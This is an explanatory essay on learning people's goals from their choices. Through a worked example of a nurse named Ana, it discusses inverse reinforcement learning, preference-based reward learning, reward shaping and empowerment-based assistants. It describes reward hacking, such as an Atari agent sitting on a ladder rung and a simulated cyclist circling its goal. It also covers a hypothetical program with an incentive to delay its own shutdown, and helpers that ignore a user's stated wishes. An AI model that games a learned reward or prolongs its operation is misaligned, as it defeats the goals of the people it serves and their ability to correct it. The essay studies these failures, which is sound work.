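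An observer who assumes the wrong level of patience can sometimes discover the mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that, for one common method, either no reward function can reproduce the behaviour, which should make the observer suspicious, or exactly one can, apart from an added constant. In the second case, the reward function fits the behaviour perfectly but may still be wrong.

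Ana's patience is hard to work out from the same shifts without further evidence. Skalse and Abate cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer with a single set of data can't learn both what a person wants and how they choose just by preferring the simplest combined explanation. The colleague would do better to find out separately how patient Ana is, for example by seeing whether she would take £50 now or £60 next month.

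### Would closer observation expose the mistake?

A person's goal affects how they act, and a close observer could notice this. Someone studying for an exam works through past papers, while someone studying for pleasure reads whatever interests them. An observer who has identified the right goal should therefore predict the details better than one who hasn't, even if both predict that the person will study. Steinhardt and Evans raise this objection to their own argument and call it reasonable.

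In Ana's case, the details have to be frequent to offset the shifts. On the colleague's figures, each accepted shift favours money by 1.19 to 1. If a detail such as swapping a shift to attend a parents' evening favours education by 3 to 1, it cancels about six accepted shifts. If the colleague notices fewer than one such detail for every six shifts Ana accepts, the evidence will still point to money.

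Steinhardt and Evans answer the objection with an example from language software. Linguists hold that sentences are built like trees, with phrases inside larger phrases. Yet programs that treated a sentence as a sequence, and guessed each word from the words before it, predicted text better than programs built around trees. The tree structure improved predictions only in unusual sentences, so it barely raised the average score. Steinhardt and Evans think the same could happen with models of people's plans.

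The example shows that a cruder account of how something works can score better on average than a more accurate one, but it is a single case from another field. The colleague, who wants to know Ana's ends, doesn't have to average and can look for the unusual situations in which the two accounts disagree.

A shortcut to the goal is one such situation. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a program that has watched 99 days of boring work will predict more of the same even when a quicker route to the goal opens up. If an aunt offered to pay all the school fees, a nurse who was saving only for those fees would cut down on shifts, whereas one who wanted money for itself would carry on. (So would a nurse who had a second use for the money, so carrying on is weaker evidence than stopping.)

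Even a complete record of what someone would do in every situation may not show what they value. Steinhardt and Evans describe a long-term smoker, Bob, who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he thinks he would relapse anyway. A program that concludes Bob values smoking would predict his behaviour well in many situations but could still be wrong about his values. Steinhardt and Evans think people recognise such cases from experience with addiction, which is hard to turn into a formal assumption. Similarly, a friend who had lived with a compulsive worker might recognise a compulsion in Ana's shifts before a program did.

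### How much people think money moves others

Human observers may also start out too ready to explain other people's behaviour by money. In 1998, Miller and Ratner asked students whether they would give blood, and what share of their peers would. Experimental History, a psychology newsletter, reports these answers:

| | For nothing | For $15 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you give blood? | 63% | 73% | 10 points |
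| Would your peers? | 32% | 62% | 30 points |

The students thought payment would affect their peers about three times as much as they said it would affect themselves. The 10-point difference it made to their answers about themselves wasn't statistically significant.

The original study was small, but its result has held up. Lyu, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, repeated two of its parts with 800 people in the United States and 799 in Britain, after publishing their plans. Participants again overestimated the effect of payment on blood donation, by 0.59 standard deviations in the American sample and 0.57 in the British one, a medium-sized effect by the conventions of psychology. They also overestimated how much people's views on smoking policy depend on whether they smoke, by 0.75 and 0.84 standard deviations respectively. So people seem to overestimate the influence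 of self-interest in general, not only of money. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists this as the study's only replication, and as a success, in its entry *The disparity between the actual and assumed power of self-interest*.

These studies compare what people expect of others with what people say about themselves, and people may describe themselves too favorably. Experimental History notes that only about 3% of people donate blood, far fewer than the 63% who said they would. People may also misjudge how they respond to payment. Medical Xpress (2013) describes a field study of nearly 100,000 donors at 72 American Red Cross blood drives in northern Ohio, half of which offered gift cards. Among people who had given before, a $5 card raised the likelihood of giving by 26% and a $10 card by 52%. Some regular donors switched to the drives with gift cards, so part of that rise may be donations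 they would have made elsewhere. Even so, payment probably affects people more than they admit, and the students' guesses about their peers were perhaps closer to the truth than the comparison suggests.

People who respond to a payment needn't be doing it for the money. Bruers, Ooghe and Schokkaert (2025), in *Small Quasi-Cash Rewards*, found that a small extra coupon strongly increased voluntary plasma donations. A follow-up survey suggested that donors may have wanted to give something in return for the coupon and may have taken it as a sign that plasma was needed more. An observer who saw only that donations rose with the coupon would probably have attributed the increase to the coupon's cash value.

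The same pattern appears in how people explain why they work. Experimental History describes a survey in which people said that they worked to feel good about themselves and for freedom, respect and the chance to learn, but that others worked for money and job security. In another survey, people rated every kind of need as more important to themselves than to others, but the gap was widest for needs such as finding meaning in life. People also underrate the kinder motives of others. In *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, Zhao and Epley found that people who needed help underestimated how willing others were to give it. They used scenarios, recalled experiences and live meetings, with 2,118 people in the United States.

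An observer can overrate how much money motivates people without thinking that money is their final end. A student who thinks his classmates would give blood only for $15 may assume that they want the money for groceries. To test whether students also mistake money for a final end, researchers could ask them whether their classmates would still want $15 that they could never spend. Probably few students would say yes.

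A colleague who overrates money could still make the further mistake more easily. Suppose this habit led the colleague to think, before seeing Ana work any shifts, that she was three times as likely to want money for itself as to be saving for her children's education. After twenty shifts and the tuition payment, the odds would be about even, instead of nearly 3 to 1 for education.

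## What happens when a helper acts on the mistake

If Ana's colleague mistakenly believes that she wants money for itself, the belief alone does her little harm. The mistake matters more when someone uses it to make decisions for her. Suppose a program manages Ana's diary and decides which shifts she works. If it has recorded money as her final goal, it may fill the diary with shifts and never book the holiday she was working to pay for.

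*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, begins with King Midas, who wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold and loses his food and his daughter. In chess, a programmer can avoid Midas's mistake by writing down the whole goal, scoring a win as 1, a loss as −1 and every other position as 0. A player protects the queen only because this helps to win, so it earns no points of its own. Nobody can write down what Ana wants as completely, so programmers try to learn it from her choices.

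### How choices teach a program to reward the means

In the usual method, which Christiano and others made popular in 2017, a person sees two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The program then looks for a reward function that gives the preferred clips more reward. The method assumes that the person follows the softmax rule and compares only the rewards inside the clips.

Van Roy imagines a robot in a grid of squares, rewarded only for reaching the top right corner. In one clip the robot moves towards the corner and in the other it moves away, without reaching it in either. Both clips contain zero reward, so the method predicts that people will pick between them at random, but nearly everyone would pick the first.

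Marklund and colleagues therefore assume that people score a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the situation in which it stops:

$$\text{score} = r(s_0) + r(s_1) + \dots + r(s_{T-1}) + V(s_T).$$

They then ask what the usual method learns from people who choose this way. Take the simplest clips, which last one step. Both start in situation $s$; one leads to $a$ and the other to $b$. The person compares $r(s)+V(a)$ with $r(s)+V(b)$. The $r(s)$ cancels, so the choice depends only on $V(a)-V(b)$. The program assumes that only reward counts, so it explains the same choice by the difference between its learned rewards, $\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)$. It can match the person's choices exactly only if

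$$\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)=V(a)-V(b).$$

If the program sees enough comparisons, and a chain of them links every situation to every other, the learned reward equals value plus a constant. The constant doesn't change which plans look best. With longer clips, the program learns some mixture of reward and value.

After one-step comparisons, the program would treat Ana's full wallet as just as good in itself as the week at the sea it pays for.

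Marklund and colleagues let $V$ be whatever value the person attaches to each situation, so the proof in the extended version of their paper doesn't require those values to be correct. If Ana wrongly believes that a certificate will get her promoted, the program will learn to reward the certificate.

### A program that never books the day out

To find out how much harm this can do, Marklund and colleagues built a world with three situations: a common one, a means and an end. Ana's diary can stand in for it. An ordinary day has a reward of 0 for her, and on each one there is a 1 in 100 chance that overtime comes up. A day of overtime has a reward of −1 because it is tiring. Its pay buys a day out worth 100 to her, after which the ordinary days begin again. She can also put off the day out and work another day of overtime, and another, for as long as she likes. (The model has no savings account,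 so a month of overtime buys the same single day out as one shift.)

The best plan is to take the overtime when it comes and then go on the day out. One round lasts 102 days on average, made up of 100 ordinary days, one of overtime and one out. Ana's average reward is

$$\frac{100\times 0-1+100}{102}\approx 0.97 \text{ a day.}$$

Now suppose the program assigns a value of 5 to a day of overtime instead of −1 and gets everything else right. It then calculates an average of $(5+100)/102\approx 1.03$ a day for Ana's best plan and 5 a day for permanent overtime. So it keeps her on overtime, and she gets −1 a day, the lowest average possible in this world.

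A credit of 5 is small next to the 100 for the day out, but a smaller one would have the same effect. A condition in the extended version implies that the program keeps Ana at work whenever it credits overtime with more than 0.99. A day of overtime has a value about 97 higher than an ordinary day, almost all of it from the day out. A reward function that mixes 97% of Ana's true reward with 3% of value would therefore be enough to keep her at work. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed share of value, however small, the program picks the worst plan if the end is good enough and rare enough.

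### When the mistake is costly

The error does so much harm in this world because the best situation can't occur often, and because the helper can return as often as it likes to a means that has a high value but a reward well below the average.

Changing the first feature makes the same error harmless. If overtime came up every day, a round would take three days, and the program would count $(5+100)/3=35$ a day for the best plan against 5 for staying at work. It would choose the wrong plan only if it credited overtime with more than 50. The second feature matters as much, because if the hospital never allowed two days of overtime in a row, the program couldn't leave Ana there.

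Saving money for a large purchase has both features. Ana will buy a first flat only once, but she can put money aside every month for decades. How much she would lose depends on how much she minds the work. If she likes working on the ward at night, she would lose much less than the model predicts from a program that keeps her there.

The theorems about severe harm cover only this small world. Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem to later work, and they concede that the rewards that programs learn in practice are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They expect the problem to arise more widely, but they support this only with examples.

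One example is a hypothetical therapy program for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to wait a minute before washing their hands, then gradually longer. A program that learned from professionals' choices between transcripts would probably reward these early successes. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, so the program might keep asking for one-minute delays forever. Marklund and colleagues expect the provider to notice and fix this, but another intermediate step might then need its own fix. In another of their examples, someone wants a program to shut down. If the program is rewarded for steps towards shutting down, it has an incentive to stay on and keep taking them.

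### The agent on the ladder

Something similar had already happened in video games. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained programs on nine Atari games without letting them see the score. The programs learned from an expert's play and from comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds long. In a separate test, the researchers froze the reward function learned in a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent's reward as measured by the frozen function kept rising while its real score collapsed.

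In Montezuma's Revenge the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe a video from the study in which the agent reaches the top rung and stays there. The agent could get the key only once, but it could collect the learned reward for being at the top of the ladder at every step.

This supports what Marklund and colleagues say about the consequences of rewarding a means, but only weakly supports their explanation of how the reward gets there. Most of the comparisons in the 2018 study came from software that judged clips by the game's true score. The frozen reward functions probably came from those runs, because the researchers picked the best of several and had only one run per game with human judges. Software that counts points doesn't care what a clip might lead to. Ibarz and colleagues suggest instead that the learned rewards were badly timed, so that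 an agent could collect them without doing what earned the points. (Van Roy presents the ladder as a result of human choices and credits it to the 2017 study by Christiano and others.)

The human judges in the same study are better evidence. Ibarz and colleagues told them to judge only the outcome they could see, but they evidently looked further ahead. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit when play restarted. In the games that need exploration, they preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere useful. This preference created what the researchers call "reward pits", where agents got stuck repeating fruitless actions.

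Ibarz and colleagues found that agents kept exploiting the reward function only when it was frozen. If people keep comparing clips during training, they can mark down an agent that sits on a ladder. Ana could likewise correct her diary program, and presumably would after a few weeks of constant overtime. But continued feedback helps only if people stop approving of the means. In Pong and Breakout, human judges gave feedback throughout training, but their agents still did clearly worse than those trained with software that judged by points.

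### Charging for what the helper credits

Programmers often reward progress on purpose, because a program rewarded only at the end learns slowly. This practice, called reward shaping, can go wrong in the same way. Marklund and colleagues recall a 1998 program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle and got a reward for moving closer to its destination. It learned to circle the destination, collecting a reward for each approach without ever arriving.

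In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell found a way to add such rewards without changing which plans are best. Give each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, for example one point for every £100 in Ana's account. For each step from $s$ to the next situation $s'$, add the change in that number:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ measures patience, as before. With $\gamma=1$, Ana's program gets a point when she earns £100 and loses a point when she spends it. Over the first two steps, the extra reward adds up to

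$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big]=\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The number for the middle situation appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. The same happens at every later step, so after $T$ steps only the two ends are left:

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If $\gamma$ is below 1 and Ana's balance can't grow without limit, the first term shrinks towards zero as time goes on. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on how much money she started with. Every plan gets the same extra amount, so the best plan without the extra reward is still the best plan with it.

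The last term matters if the program stops counting rewards on a fixed date. A program with $\gamma=1$ that adds up its rewards on 31 December would keep the credit for any money still in the account, so it could score higher by delaying Ana's spending until January. To prevent this, the programmer has to set the number assigned to the final balance to zero.

In the overtime example, the program can add 6 when Ana starts overtime, turning −1 into 5, as long as it subtracts 6 when she leaves for the day out. The table shows the long-run average per day under different ways of counting. For the third row, I set the value of an ordinary day to 0.

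| How the program counts | Overtime once, then the day out | Overtime for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's true rewards | 0.97 | −1 |
| Overtime credited with 5 | 1.03 | 5 |
| Value used as reward | 1.92 | 97 |
| 6 added on starting overtime, 6 taken away on leaving | 0.97 | −1 |

Crediting Ana for having money causes harm only because the helper repeats the credit every day and never takes it back.

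### Why approximate versions still fail

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) start from a different account of how people compare clips. They argue that people judge each step by how far it falls short of the best step available. The formal measure is the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best step and negative for any other. In the overtime example, going on the day out scores 0 and another day of overtime scores −1.97, because Ana loses 1 by working and misses the 0.97 a day she could have averaged.

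For one-step clips with the same starting point, this account and that of Marklund and colleagues predict the same choices. The two results differ because a program that attaches reward to situations learns their value and counts it again each day Ana stays, while one that attaches reward to steps can learn the advantage. Using the exact advantage as a reward is the same as shaping with $\Phi=V$, which Ng and colleagues singled out as especially good. Knox and colleagues prove that this reward leaves the best plans unchanged.

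A real program learns only approximate credits and charges, so they may not quite cancel. Suppose a program has to save for Ana's deposit and then pay it. It has learned a credit of 6 for moving £600 into her savings account and a charge of 5.9 for moving it back. It gains 0.1 from every round trip, so it can move the money back and forth forever instead of paying the deposit. If it lost 0.1 on every round trip, it would hurry to finish, even in a task it ought to keep doing.

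More comparisons don't necessarily remove the error, because adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change the comparison between two clips of equal length. The constant can still change whether finishing the task looks better than continuing. Knox and colleagues reduced the problem by including clips that continue past the end of the task and giving zero reward to each step after the end. This brought the score of the best step closer to 0, though not all the way in every situation.

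Knox and colleagues tested the effect of these round trips in 90 small grid worlds, with simulated people whose choices fit their account exactly. Across 1,080 runs, they compared a program that added up the learned scores over time with one that simply took the highest-scoring step. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the gain or loss from the round trips correctly predicted which would do better. Marklund and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such programs do poorly. Knox and colleagues themselves call the mistake "not ruinous" on average, though they warn against relying on that.

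Ana's program would also choose correctly if it took the highest-scoring step, as Knox and colleagues recommend when the scores are advantages. Even with value in place of reward, the day out scores 99 and another day of overtime 97, so the program would book the day out. But such a program can do little more than follow Ana's own idea of the best next step. If a cheaper way to have the day out appeared, scores learned earlier wouldn't reflect it, and the program would need her actual rewards to find it. Van Roy describes a method that learns reward and value together from the same choices, which would help as long as some of those choices make it possible to tell the two apart.

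### Supplying common means on purpose

A helper that recognizes it doesn't know Ana's final goals can respond by giving her things that are useful for many different goals, such as money or time. This resembles Rawls's proposal to measure people's shares by primary goods. Unlike the diary program, this helper leaves Ana to decide how to use what it gives her.

Researchers often build such helpers to increase a person's "empowerment", meaning how much the person's actions affect what happens next. They measure it as the number of bits of information that the person's action gives about the future situation. If Ana is at the junction and equally likely to take any of three trains to different places, her empowerment is $\log_2 3\approx 1.58$ bits. On the lake train, she ends up at the lake whatever she does, so her empowerment is 0. If a helper with a car didn't know where she wanted to go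 and tried to increase her empowerment, it would drive her to the junction.

An early version, *AvE* (2020) by Du and colleagues, had a simulated person act at random and measured how widely the final situations varied. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers and colleagues object that this measure is hard to extend to complicated settings and doesn't necessarily help people reach their goals. Their own measure uses the person's actual actions. They compare a good helper to a parent who equips a child to make choices without prescribing the result. Their method beat earlier ones on artificial tests, including one with obstacles in a grid, and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

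Myers and colleagues also prove that if the helper looks far enough ahead, raising a person's empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward across people's goals. The proof assumes that these goals are spread evenly over all the possibilities and that any situation remains reachable. Neither assumption holds for Ana, because nurses' goals cluster around things like homes and children, and she can't undo a missed funeral. Even where the assumptions hold, a guarantee about the average over many goals doesn't protect a person with an unusual one.

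The measure also gives odd results for people who know what they want. If Ana always takes the train to the coast, her action carries no information, because an observer could have predicted it. Her measured empowerment at the junction is therefore 0, the same as on the lake train, although she can reach the coast only from the junction.

A helper that aims at empowerment can also come close to the original mistake. It gets a reward each day for the options Ana has, just as the diary program got 5 for each day of overtime. It can't simply stop her from using them, because her empowerment would drop if her actions made no difference. But if it can either give her £40,000 or put the same sum into a flat, it will tend to give her the cash, even after she has told it she wants the flat.

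One remedy is for the helper to ask Ana what she wants and take her word for it. Van Roy suggests that Midas's genie could have asked, "are you really sure? even food?" A helper that keeps learning about a person's goals can ask when it is unsure and the stakes are high, as Ana's diary program could on the second day of overtime. Asking about everything would take up her time, one of the common means the program was supposed to provide.

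### Options taken from other people

Giving Ana more options may leave someone else with fewer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else to arrange their own work. This doesn't require ill will, because the assistant treats the others' lost flexibility as part of the environment.

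Researchers studied the problem in simulated grids with a user, a bystander and a helper that could move boxes out of the way. The user and the bystander each scored a point for reaching a goal, and a new goal then appeared elsewhere. The researchers trained the helper to raise the user's empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference helper, such as one that acts at random. The bystander had less empowerment with the trained helper in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated grids, depending on the conditions.

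Yang and colleagues also prove that the bystander must lose overall if two conditions hold. First, the helper has to choose moves that help the user and hurt the bystander more often than the reference helper does. Second, the resulting losses have to outweigh whatever the bystander gains from the helper's other moves. For example, if the harmful moves take at least 5 bits from the bystander in total and the other moves give back at most 4, the bystander still loses overall.

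The range is wide partly because different objectives led to very different rates of harm on the same grids. A more capable helper didn't always cause more harm. The grids are simple, though, and the simulated bystanders follow fixed plans, whereas real people would complain or start reserving rooms themselves.

How much others lose also depends on which common means the helper supplies. Teaching Ana to read a contract takes nothing from anyone else on her ward, but giving her extra shifts or first pick of the rota leaves less for her colleagues because these are limited. If her program reserved all ten of next month's extra shifts so that she could choose among them later, a nurse who needed just one to pay the rent couldn't get it. A helper could count that nurse's options as well as Ana's, but then somebody would have to decide how much of Ana's freedom to give up for the other nurse's.
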